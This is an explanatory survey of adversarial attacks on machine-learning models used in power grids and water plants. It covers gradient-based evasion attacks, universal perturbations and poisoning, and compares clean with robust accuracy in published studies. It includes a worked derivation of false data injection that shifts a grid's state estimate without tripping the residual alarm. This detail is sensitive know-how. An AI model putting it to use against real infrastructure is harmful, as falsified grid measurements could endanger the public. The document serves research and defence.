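# Adversarial vulnerability of machine-learning models in cyber-physical systems, and why many studies overlooked it

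## Learned models in physical infrastructure and how they can be attacked

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that networked computers monitor and control, such as a power grid, a water plant or a self-driving car. Engineers increasingly build machine-learning models into these systems to predict instability, flag abnormal readings and choose control actions. A model is adversarially vulnerable if someone can make it give wrong outputs by altering its inputs, often by amounts too small for an operator to notice. Many of the models proposed for infrastructure score above 95% on ordinary test data but far lower once an attacker alters that data. Many domain studies (papers from the engineering field concerned with the physical system, rather than from security or machine learning) report only the score on ordinary data. Researchers disagree about how much this omission matters, since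 an attacker also needs access to the measurements and a way past the system's other safeguards.

Cyber-physical systems differ from ordinary data processing because they involve feedback. Olowononi, Rawat and Liu (2021), in *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems*, describe a loop in which sensors measure the process, software uses the measurements to make a decision, and an actuator such as a valve or circuit breaker carries it out, which affects the next measurements. A classification error that might be harmless when labelling photographs can open a breaker when the model is classifying the state of a power grid. They also note that attackers can already interfere with the traffic between sensors and actuators at many points, and that learned models add another, because their outputs depend entirely on data that someone may have tampered with.

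### From a meter to a control action

A meter in a substation measures the power flowing along one line and sends its reading to a control centre, where a telemetry system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) stores it with thousands of others. Because meters drift and fail, a program called a state estimator finds the set of voltages and angles, the "state" of the grid, that best fits all the readings together. Staff and software then run a contingency analysis to work out what would happen if, for example, a generator broke down next. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) explains that the result is used to control the grid, and that the operator may raise the output of another generator as a precaution. A flow chart in Kundur's *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid* shows that preventive, emergency and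 restorative control all depend on the state estimate.

A stability predictor takes readings or estimated states and predicts whether the grid will return to normal operation after a disturbance. That prediction then informs a decision. One common training set simulates a grid of just four nodes. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report from IEEE PSRC, the engineering committee on grid protection, lists the early detection of voltage instability among "emerging applications", which suggests that this use is less settled than the number of papers on it might imply.

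An anomaly detector sits beside the main path. Engineers train it mostly on normal operation, and it raises an alarm when readings depart from that pattern, typically by more than a set threshold. A learned controller sits at the end of the path, and its output is the action itself. Most are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually settles on a policy, which is a rule that maps each state to an action. PNNL, a US national laboratory, names HADREC as one designed for grids. It is a real-time emergency controller based on deep reinforcement learning.

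The consequences of a model's error depend partly on where the model sits in the control path. An operator may still overrule a stability predictor that is wrong. If an anomaly detector misses something, nobody receives a warning to check further. A learned controller's wrong output may reach the equipment without any human review.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, includes a table of where machine-learning models fit in the Purdue Model, a standard division of industrial networks into layers. Level 0 holds sensors and actuators, and levels 4 and 5 hold business systems. Predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3, while large language models typically belong to the business layers. At level 1, some modern controllers already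 run small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads and keep equipment in a known safe state. At level 2, models analyse supervisory data for early signs of equipment trouble, and at level 3 they predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators. The table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show how widely the models are installed. Most of the listed uses advise a person, with the local controllers as the main exception. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, also describes decision support that gives control-room staff recommendations in real time.

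### Adversarial examples and how attackers compute them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such examples for deep networks that classify images. They computed a barely perceptible change to a picture that maximised the network's prediction error, and the network then mislabelled the picture. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different pictures. Theorists still study the phenomenon, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reaches the conclusion given in its title.

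Formally, let x be an input (say, a list of sensor readings), y its correct label, f the model, and L a loss function, which is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for a change d that solves

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of d, and ε is the upper limit on it. Researchers often use the maximum norm, under which ‖d‖ is the largest change to any single entry. With ε = 0.02, the attacker may change every reading at once, but none by more than 0.02. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the set of permitted changes as central, because a claim of robustness is meaningless without stating which changes it covers.

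The fast gradient sign method solves this problem approximately in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each reading, the rate at which the loss would rise if that reading rose slightly. They keep only the sign of each entry and move every reading by the full allowance in the direction that increases the loss:

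d = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

On a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, this attack raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger neural network to 89.4%. An ε of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the digits easily.

Small changes to a model's inputs can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of 100 readings, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. Moving every reading by 0.02 in the harmful direction shifts the sum by 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the sum by about 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images of digits with random noise added. Those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples, hardly better than a network without such training. A domain study that adds random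 sensor noise and finds its accuracy unchanged therefore shows that the model tolerates worn instruments, but reveals little about whether it can withstand an attacker.

Goodfellow and colleagues went further and argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, like the weighted sum above. This explanation is contested, though the attack works whether or not it is correct. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and found that an input and its adversarial counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one.

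Projected gradient descent repeats the step many times with a smaller stride α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ).

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any reading more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range after each step. Recomputing the gradient at every step lets the attack follow curves in the loss that a single step would overshoot. The fast gradient sign method is the special case with one step of size ε.

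The loss has many local peaks, so the attack might often stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other attack relying only on gradients will do much better. Their experiments cannot rule out rare, isolated peaks. It is reasonable to expect similar results for grid or water data, but the experiments do not show this because they used only images.

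### One change for every input

Both methods compute a fresh change for each input. In a running plant this is a real burden, because the attacker would have to read the current measurements, calculate and inject the result before the next reading arrives. A universal perturbation removes the burden: it is one fixed change v that misleads the model on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it by two conditions, a limit on its size and a minimum success rate:

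‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here P is the probability over inputs drawn from the ordinary data distribution, ξ is the size limit, and δ is the share of inputs on which the attacker is willing to fail. To find v, the procedure goes through a sample of inputs. Whenever the current v leaves a label unchanged, the procedure adds the smallest change to v that would flip that label, then shrinks the total back within the limit.

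Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images to compute, for each of six well-known networks, a single nearly invisible pattern that could be added to any image. On 50,000 other images, these patterns changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network. The pattern computed for one of the networks also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five. For infrastructure, such patterns matter more than attacks computed separately for each input, at least in principle, because an attacker could add a constant offset to a set of sensors without calculating anything during the attack.

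### Poisoning, and what the attacker knows

All of the attacks described so far are evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a finished model. Poisoning attacks corrupt the data from which a model learns. The taxonomy of attacks published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, supplies most of the current vocabulary and separates poisoning attacks by aim. An attacker may want to degrade the model generally, cause errors on a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a wrong output whenever it appears later. The earliest poisoning attacks that NIST cites, from 2006 and 2008, targeted software that recognised computer worms and spam. An anomaly detector that its owners retrain on recent operating data is an obvious target, because anyone who can influence that data can influence what the detector will treat as normal.

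A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can read and can change. On knowledge, the literature uses a scale with three marks:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute the gradients above exactly.
- In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows part of this, for example the architecture but not the parameters, or has data similar to the training data.
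- In a black-box attack, the attacker knows the model only through its outputs or through a substitute.

Keeping a model secret gives it limited protection. An attacker who can submit inputs and observe outputs can estimate the gradient by trial, and NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who cannot query the model can train a substitute on similar data and develop an attack against that. The attack may also work on the original, because different models tend to fail on the same inputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, but defends white-box tests as a way to learn how a system performs in the worst case. A white-box result is therefore best read as a measurement of the model, and only indirectly as a prediction of what an intruder would achieve.

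However much an attacker knows about the model, they must be able to change at least some of its input to carry out any evasion attack. In a plant, that usually means controlling a sensor, a communication link or a computer that stores readings.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Two numbers summarise how a classifier performs with and without an attacker. For N test inputs x₁ … x_N with correct labels y₁ … y_N, write 1[·] for a quantity that equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

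clean accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ],

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ min over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + d) = yᵢ ].

Because of the minimum, an input counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted change. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, since d = 0 is always permitted. If a model labels 970 of 1,000 grid states correctly, and an attacker can change the label of 600 of those within the limit, the model's clean accuracy is 97% and its robust accuracy is 37%.

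Researchers cannot test every possible perturbation d, so they run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. The figure also depends on ε, so "37% robust accuracy" is meaningless unless ε is stated. Learned controllers should be judged instead by how much reward or physical safety they lose under attack.

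### False data injection

The idea that an attacker might falsify measurements reached power grids independently of research on neural networks. Four years before Szegedy and colleagues reported on image classifiers, Liu, Ning and Reiter described false data injection, in which an attacker feeds falsified measurements to the computers that monitor or control a physical system. The attack they described targeted the grid's state estimator, which uses no machine learning.

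They work with the linearised (DC) model of the grid, in which

z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x the list of n state variables, e the meter errors, and H a matrix determined by the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The grid has more meters than state variables, so the estimator can compare readings with one another. It calculates the weighted least-squares estimate x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. It then computes the residual z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those the estimated state would produce. If the length of the residual exceeds a threshold τ, the software reports bad data. Engineers set τ from the known spread of meter errors to keep false alarms rare.

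Now let an attacker add a vector a to the readings, chosen so that a = Hc for some non-zero vector c. Substituting z + Hc into the formula for the estimate gives x̂ + c, because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual is unchanged, but the estimate has moved by c, which the attacker can choose freely. The falsified readings are the ones the grid would have produced, with the same measurement errors, if its true state had been x + c.

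For example, if three equally accurate meters read the same quantity, H is a column of three ones and the estimate is the average of the readings. Let the threshold be 0.05, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% if each meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Case | Readings | Estimate | Length of residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.02, 0.99, 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.024 | No |
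| 0.1 added to all three | 1.12, 1.09, 1.09 | 1.100 | 0.024 | No |
| 0.1 added to the first only | 1.12, 0.99, 0.99 | 1.033 | 0.106 | Yes |

Adding 0.1 to all three meter readings corresponds to c = 0.1 and goes undetected. Adding it to only one reading fits no value of c, so the readings become inconsistent and the residual more than quadruples. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (2020) points out that an attack vector that only roughly equals Hc also goes undetected as long as the residual stays below τ.

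In the toy case the attacker must control every meter. In a large grid the attacker needs a smaller share of the meters, because each meter depends on only a few state variables. In simulations on a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled 10 meters could in most cases introduce a chosen error into one state variable.

Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledged practical obstacles to the attack in 2009. The attacker must know H, which changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance and which normally only the control centre holds, and must also tamper with meters that are often behind locked fences. They nevertheless warned of possible "catastrophic impacts". They were more restrained in the journal version, published under the same title in 2011, where they noted that experienced operators may notice something is wrong, and that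 an attack built on the linear model may have limited effect on a large grid, where the true equations are non-linear. Xiao and Weng (2026) have since weakened the second reservation by showing, in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, that residual tests can also fail under the full non-linear (AC) equations when the falsified readings remain consistent with those equations.

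Liu, Ning and Reiter were computer scientists, but their result appears to have reached power engineers, since the 2011 article already cites six papers from the previous year that respond to the attack. Power engineers had also published as early as 1989 on errors that the residual test cannot detect. Falsified measurements were thus a familiar subject in grid research before anyone had computed an adversarial example for a deep network.

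Attack vectors of the form Hc, which the residual test misses, were also a reason to bring in learned models. For this reason, the 2020 autoencoder study uses an anomaly detector, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal measurements. The assumed attacker disguises electricity consumption by rewriting load, generation and power-flow readings together, and so also controls what enters the detector. Studies of this kind therefore already assume the access that an evasion attack requires, but it remains open whether the attacker also knows enough about the detector to use that access.

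## The case for judging these models by accuracy on clean data

Studies that report only clean accuracy rarely explain why, so readers have to infer the reasons from their introductions and choice of test data. Together the reasons make a serious case, whose main premise is that weather, failing equipment and sudden changes in demand destabilize grids far more often than attackers do. Ali, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models for smart grid stability prediction*, name variable weather, rising demand and component failures among the stresses on conventional grids. Subramanian and Stonier (2026), in *Hybrid machine learning framework for electrical grid stability prediction*, link instability to unexpected changes in load or generation. These remarks imply the premise but don't quantify it.

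If the premise is right, a good deal follows. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, A the model's clean accuracy and R its accuracy on the altered inputs. Its overall error rate is then

(1 − q)(1 − A) + q(1 − R).

In the earlier example, A = 97% and R = 37%. If, for illustration, an attacker alters one input in 10,000, ordinary mistakes add 3 percentage points to the error rate and the attacker adds about 0.006. A defence that lowered clean accuracy by one point would cause more than 150 times as many errors as it could prevent. The main weakness of this calculation is that it treats all errors as equally harmful, while an attacker would wait for a moment when an error does the most damage.

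Studies are more explicit about speed. Subramanian and Stonier consider the standard physics-based methods important but computationally demanding, and "not suitable for real-time monitoring" of large, fast-changing systems. *AI grid stability monitoring* criticizes conventional estimators on similar grounds. Elektrotehnicki Institut Nikola Tesla's *Dataset for Transient Stability Assessment of IEEE 39-Bus System* (2024) contains 12,852 simulations of short circuits on a standard test grid with 39 nodes (buses). Generating them took 5,840 seconds, or about 0.45 seconds for each ten-second simulation. That is faster than real time, but the measurements supplied for prediction cover only the first 0.6 seconds after the fault clears. Simulating a single scenario from the moment the fault clears would take up most of that interval, and a national grid has far more than 39 nodes. By contrast,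 Ali and colleagues cite a classifier for a four-node grid that needs 4.17 microseconds per prediction.

Another stated reason for wanting accurate models is the danger of missing an instability. Subramanian and Stonier warn that "interpreting an unstable grid state as stable could increase system risk", and therefore report results for the two classes separately. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) uses a classifier to predict whether disconnecting a given load would leave a 14-node grid stable, with an adjustable threshold that makes it more or less cautious. At the reported setting, the classifier passed only about 1% of 1,962 unstable cases as stable, but it also rejected about a third of the 599 stable ones. This is a careful safeguard against ordinary errors, and the same concern would also justify checking whether someone could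 cause a miss on purpose.

Many of the proposed models would only advise an operator, who could overrule them. Subramanian and Stonier, for example, present theirs as suited to monitoring and "decision support". This defence does not apply to the design in *Hybrid ML-RL Approach for Smart Grid Stability Prediction and Optimized Control Strategy* (Islam, Dutta and Mruthyunjaya, 2025). There, a prediction of "unstable" activates a reinforcement-learning controller that raises, lowers or maintains power without human intervention. If the classifier wrongly predicts "stable", the controller does not start. Islam and colleagues tested neither the classifier nor the controller under attack.

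These studies seem to treat network security as another team's job, though this has to be inferred from where they mention it. Ali and colleagues list cybersecurity among the technical challenges of smart grids, alongside energy storage and regulation, and mention machine learning as a way to spot intrusions, but they don't mention there that the model itself might need protecting. The closest to an explicit statement comes from the designers of decentral smart grid control, the pricing scheme behind a dataset that many stability studies use. Their 2015 proposal, *Decentral Smart Grid Control*, lists cyber security among the limitations of smart grids that collect consumer data centrally. *A smart grid*, a Max Planck Society article on the research, describes hacker attacks and data protection as "problems that do not arise with a fully decentral solution".

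### A grid in which frequency sets the price

The frequency of an alternating-current grid rises when producers supply more power than consumers use, and falls when they supply less. Under decentral smart grid control, each participant measures the frequency locally with cheap equipment, and the price of power falls as the measured frequency rises. This gives consumers a reason to correct the imbalance without instructions from a central computer.

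Schäfer, Grabow and colleagues (2016), in *Taming Instabilities in Power Grid Networks by Decentralized Control*, write the price as p = p₀ − c₁ω, where ω is the deviation from normal frequency and p₀ is the price when ω = 0. They assume that participants respond in proportion to the price, which changes a participant's power from P to

P + c₂(p − p₀) = P − γω, with γ = c₁c₂.

P is positive for a producer and negative for a consumer. When the frequency is too high, the term −γω is negative, so consumers draw more power and producers supply less. The coefficient γ is proportional to price elasticity, which measures how strongly a participant responds to price.

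Participants don't respond instantly, however, and a late correction can do harm. Suppose the frequency swings with a period of two seconds. A consumer who reacts one second late will increase consumption just as the frequency has dropped below normal, which pushes it down further. Schäfer and colleagues found this effect at delays of around one second in a small star-shaped grid. Their remedy is to base the price on the average frequency over a time window. With a two-second window, the instabilities disappeared for all delays below about 7 seconds, but longer delays still destabilised the grid.

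The full equation for participant j is

d²θⱼ/dt² = Pⱼ − α dθⱼ/dt + Σₖ Kⱼₖ sin(θₖ − θⱼ) − (γⱼ/T)[θⱼ(t − τⱼ) − θⱼ(t − τⱼ − T)].

Here θⱼ is the angle of the participant's rotating machine relative to the grid's normal rotation, so dθⱼ/dt is the frequency deviation ω. The constant α describes damping, and Kⱼₖ is the most power that the line between j and k can carry. The last term is the price response, which contains the average frequency deviation over the T seconds that ended τⱼ seconds ago.

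### The 10,000 cases and what they were for

Arzamasov (2018), in *Electrical Grid Stability Simulated Data*, applied this equation to a grid with one producer at the centre and three consumers around it. The averaging time (2 seconds), line strength and damping are the same in all 10,000 cases. The other quantities vary and form the 12 inputs.

| Inputs | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| τ₁ to τ₄ | Reaction time of the producer and the three consumers | 0.5 to 10 seconds |
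| p₂ to p₄ | Power of each consumer | −2 to −0.5 |
| p₁ | Power of the producer | Equal to total consumption |
| g₁ to g₄ | Coefficient proportional to price elasticity (γ above) | 0.05 to 1 |

Since p₁ follows from the other three powers, only 11 inputs are independent. Wood (2020) explains in *Predicting Stability of a Decentralized Power Grid* that the cases come from a Latin hypercube design, which spreads samples evenly across each input's range, with no dependence between the participants.

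The label depends on whether small disturbances around steady operation grow or die out. Such a disturbance is a sum of terms that grow or shrink as e^(λt), where each λ is a root of the system's characteristic equation. The delays give this equation infinitely many roots, but only finitely many can have a positive real part. The dataset records the largest real part. If it is positive, at least one term grows and the case is unstable. In one case the reaction times are 2.95, 3.07, 8.38 and 9.78 seconds and the largest real part is 0.06 per second, so a small disturbance would eventually double about every 12 seconds. Another case is stable even though one producer takes 9.3 seconds to react, which illustrates why the label is hard to guess from the inputs. The label does not cover large disturbances, which Schäfer and colleagues had to examine separately with long simulations.

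The dataset's creator wanted to understand the pricing scheme. In *Towards Concise Models of Grid Stability*, Arzamasov, Böhm and Jochem (2018) looked for short rules that describe when a grid using the scheme is stable. According to Wood, their decision trees classified about 80% of cases correctly, which is modest but reasonable if the aim is a rule people can read. In *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, Arzamasov (2019) then used a more accurate model as a stand-in for the simulator. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learned from a few hundred simulated cases and labelled 100,000 new ones. A second algorithm then searched these for ranges of inputs that lead to instability. Across 33 test problems, the method needed about 75% fewer simulations. The paper calls its own four-consumer version of the grid a "toy example".

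For this purpose, accuracy on unaltered data is a sound test, because the analyst draws every input and nobody else can alter them. Later studies used the same data and test but proposed to monitor live grids. On a live grid, an operator would have to estimate reaction times and elasticities or ask participants for them, because they describe how participants behave and can't be read directly off a meter. A predictor that needs all 12 values in one place also brings back the central data collection that the pricing scheme was designed to avoid, along with the security problems that the scheme's designers associated with it.

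### Typical clean scores

In one such study, Subramanian and Stonier set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 cases for testing, keeping the proportion of stable and unstable cases the same in the training and test sets. They removed the column with the largest real part, since its sign shows whether a case is stable, and added seven features calculated from the 12 inputs, such as the average reaction time. They then trained six conventional models, four deep networks and a stacking ensemble, which feeds the predictions of several models into a final one. The ensemble was the most accurate, at 96.85%, or 63 errors in 2,000 cases. Subramanian and Stonier note that always answering "unstable" would score 63.8%.

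To make the predictions easier to trust, they also estimated how much each feature contributed. Two of the features they identify as informative are the sum of the four powers, and the size of that sum multiplied by the average reaction time. Production equals consumption in every case, so both features should always be zero. This makes the explanation doubtful, though the accuracy figure may still be right.

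Other studies use a version with 60,000 rows. Islam and colleagues explain that it contains the same 10,000 cases, each repeated with the three consumers in all six possible orders. The grid is symmetric, so reordering the consumers doesn't affect stability. Islam and colleagues reached 98.21% accuracy with a random forest. Ali and colleagues reached 99.95%, or about 6 errors in 12,000 test rows, with a model built from a sequence of decision trees. *Prediction of Voltage Stability in Smart Power Grids* (2023) concludes from an accuracy of 97.98% that deep learning "can be safely considered".

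| Study | Rows | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "unstable" | 10,000 | 63.8% |
| Arzamasov and colleagues, readable decision trees | 10,000 | about 80% |
| Subramanian and Stonier | 10,000 | 96.85% |
| *Prediction of Voltage Stability in Smart Power Grids* | 60,000 | 97.98% |
| Islam and colleagues | 60,000 | 98.21% |
| Ali and colleagues | 60,000 | 99.95% |

The scores on 60,000 rows should be treated with some caution, even as measures of accuracy on clean data. If a researcher randomly assigns 20% of the rows to the test set, the chance that all five reordered copies of a test row also land there is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Almost every test row therefore has a copy in the training data, unless the researcher keeps the copies together. Islam and colleagues credit the larger dataset with improving performance, and the copies may help a model learn that the order of the consumers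 is irrelevant. But a model could also score higher by recognising cases it has already seen, and the published scores don't separate the two effects. The 96.85% on the original cases is easier to interpret because those cases don't include reordered copies.

### Larger grids and water plants

The 39-bus dataset is closer to what control-room operators would see. Its 50 inputs are physical quantities at ten generators, such as power, voltage and rotor speed, and its label records whether the grid survived a short circuit. Its coverage is still narrow. Elektrotehnicki Institut Nikola Tesla varied the load between 80% and 120% of normal and the position and duration of the fault, but every disturbance was a three-phase short circuit on a line. A high score on these data would be little evidence of how well a model handles other disturbances, such as the loss of a generator. The choice of faults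 also fits the premise that disturbances have natural causes.

It is hard to tell how far such models have moved beyond simulation. Nauck, Hagenmeyer and colleagues write that graph neural networks, which take the grid's layout into account, are "increasingly deployed" for predicting stability, but they trained their own network on simulations too.

Water-plant detectors are tested under harder conditions, on data that come from working equipment and include attacks. *MAD-GAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses recordings from two test plants in Singapore, SWaT for water treatment and WADI for water distribution. Researchers had carried out 36 attacks on SWaT and 15 on WADI, for instance by falsifying a tank level so that a controller stopped a pump. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 88% of the time on SWaT and 94% on WADI.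 The paper therefore reports precision (the share of alarms that are correct), recall (the share of attack readings that trigger an alarm) and F1, which combines the two and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

Li and colleagues' detector had a best F1 of 0.77 on SWaT and 0.37 on WADI. These scores are far below the near-perfect ones on the simulated grid, though they are seven years old and newer detectors may do better. At its best setting on SWaT, the detector missed more than a third of the attack readings. Li and colleagues argue that operators can tolerate false alarms if the detector catches every attack, and they point to settings with a recall of almost 100%. On SWaT, precision at that recall was 12.2%. Since about 12% of the test readings came from attacks, raising an alarm on every reading would have done nearly as well.

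Even these scores count as clean here, because the attackers could not have shaped their false readings to get past this detector. They recorded the SWaT attacks in 2016, before the detector existed, and their aim was to disrupt the plant.

### What a clean score establishes

A clean score supports a precise claim under one condition, which is that the test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs the model will meet in use. The true accuracy then lies, with about 95% confidence, within

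± 1.96 √( A(1 − A)/N )

of the measured accuracy A on N test cases. For Subramanian and Stonier's 96.85% on 2,000 cases, the margin is about 0.8 percentage points. Compared with the 63.8% for always answering "unstable", this is strong evidence that the model has learned something real about when the simulated grid is stable. It is also a fair basis for choosing between models that will face only natural variation.

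The condition can fail even without an attacker. Real participants are unlikely to have reaction times spread evenly between 0.5 and 10 seconds, and thousands of households with the same smart meter might all react with the same delay. Engineers can reduce this problem by collecting more realistic data and testing again. More data of the same kind will not help against an attacker who studies the finished model and searches for inputs it gets wrong, as researchers have since done with predictors trained on the four-node data. The margin of error applies only to randomly drawn inputs, so it doesn't limit how often that search succeeds.

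## The case that high accuracy hides a serious weakness

In the late 2010s, researchers began to search for inputs that fool machine-learning models of the power grid. Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, noted that earlier work had attacked state estimation but had barely discussed the security of the machine-learning models then spreading through the field. They built two such models and attacked both.

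### An early test on power quality and building loads

Chen and colleagues trained the first model, a small neural network, to sort voltage signals into four classes: normal signals, sags, impulses and distortion. They used 200 signals of each class and set a quarter aside for testing. The network classified 97.5% of the test signals correctly.

Without seeing this network, the attacker in their design trains a substitute on the raw data, computes the gradient of the substitute's loss for each signal, and changes only the entries where the gradient is largest. γ sets the share of entries that change, and ε multiplies the gradient to control the size of the changes. With γ = 40% and ε = 0.1, accuracy fell to 67.5%. Even at γ = 10% and ε = 0.03, the network labelled some impulses and distortions as normal, although a technician could still have recognised them. The paper's introduction says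 over 70% of the altered signals were misclassified, which doesn't match the 67.5% accuracy in the results. The figure in the results is safer to quote. Chen and colleagues call the attack black-box, but the attacker still needs labelled data much like the original model's training data.

The second model used the previous two hours of sensor data to forecast the electricity use of a simulated 12-storey office building in Seattle. The attack on this model changed 10% of the inputs.

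| ε | Average change in temperature settings | Average change in occupancy | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0% | 0% | 5.29% |
| 0.01 | 0.35% | 2.44% | 25.90% |
| 0.03 | 1.07% | 6.94% | 31.55% |
| 0.05 | 1.86% | 12.36% | 55.37% |

At the mildest setting, the temperature settings moved by about a third of one percent and the forecast error grew almost fivefold.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Each network took less than ten seconds to train, the power-quality test set held only 200 signals, and a single gradient step is a weak attack by current standards. The study mattered because other researchers took up its question. The following year, Niazazari and Livani (2019) showed in *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* that an attacker could make a neural network misidentify the cause of a grid event, and examined how the result depended on the number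 of compromised measurements. Saber, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Detection in Differential Relays*, listed 14 earlier studies of attacks on other grid functions, from load forecasting to the calculation of optimal power flows.

### Faults and grid events

After a short circuit on a local distribution line, the operator needs to know where to send the repair crew. In *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids*, Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to identify the zone and type of a fault on a standard 13-node test feeder, using simulated voltages from four points. It identified the correct zone, out of four, in 71% of cases and the correct fault type, out of 11, in 46%. They then attacked the network with full knowledge of its parameters.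 At a perturbation size of ε = 0.04, the strongest attack cut accuracy to 16% for the zone and 5% for the type, below the 25% and 9% expected from random guessing. Random noise had much less effect.

This is a poor example of a high score hiding a weakness, because the score was never high. The attack also alters the 48 summary features that the network receives, such as a signal's energy and skewness. A real intruder would still have to find voltages that produce the altered values.

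The evidence from event classification is stronger because it uses recordings from real grids. Phasor measurement units are sensors that measure voltage, current and frequency at many places, synchronized to a shared clock. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Network-based Power System Event Classification Models* (Cheng, Yamashita and Yu, 2022) used data from 179 of these sensors in the eastern US grid and 41 in the western one. Operators' logs supplied the labels (line event, generator event, oscillation or normal operation) for 1,147 eastern and 1,204 western samples, each 12 seconds long.

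The attacks were white-box. As ε rose from 0 to 0.1 in the fast gradient sign method, the accuracy of all four classifiers dropped below 50%. Line events make up 72% of the eastern samples, so a program that labeled every sample "line event" would have been more accurate there. Cheng and colleagues also searched for the smallest change that would alter each label. These changes averaged between 1.0% and 3.9% of the size of the signal, depending on the classifier and the grid. In one example, a change of about 0.2% switched the network's label from "normal", given with 99% confidence, to "generator event".

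An attacker would rarely know a utility's model this well. *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability* (Cheng, Yu and Follum, 2025) therefore assumes an attacker who can submit up to 1,000 inputs to the classifier and observe the outputs, and who also has a substitute model trained on leaked or intercepted data. The altered signals also had to look like ordinary measurements. Their signal-to-noise ratio could shift by at most 1 decibel, less than its natural spread of 1.6 decibels, and the noise had to pass a statistical comparison with the original noise. Under these limits the attack succeeded on 36% to 65% of samples, depending on the classifier, which is a high rate for an attacker with no direct view of the model.

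### Voltage stability

Short-term voltage stability is the grid's ability to bring voltages back to acceptable levels in the first seconds after a disturbance. Models that predict it do much the same job as the stability predictors with near-perfect accuracy on unaltered data. In *Vulnerability analysis, robustness verification, and mitigation strategy*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2022) attacked such models in white-box and black-box settings and caused wrong assessments without noticeably changing the inputs. They also proposed an index of robustness that engineers could use to compare models.

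*QSTAformer* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a more recent model, shows how large the gap can be. It combines a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with a simulated quantum circuit, and its clean accuracy was about 99.9% on simulations of the 39-node test grid. Li, Ma and colleagues then altered the voltage readings within limits of 0.01 to 0.05 per unit, or 1% to 5% of nominal voltage. Before any defensive training, accuracy settled at about 20% under one grey-box attack as its strength increased, and attacks that followed the gradient step by step eventually made the model fail completely. The stable and unstable classes are almost equally common in these data, so random guessing would score about 50%, and an accuracy of 20% means the attacker is controlling most of the model's answers.

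Li and colleagues describe the alterations as within the sensors' normal error. That seems generous for the largest ones, since the measurement standard they cite limits total error to 1% in steady conditions. A 5% alteration might still go unnoticed during a disturbance, when voltages are already changing, but their experiments don't test this.

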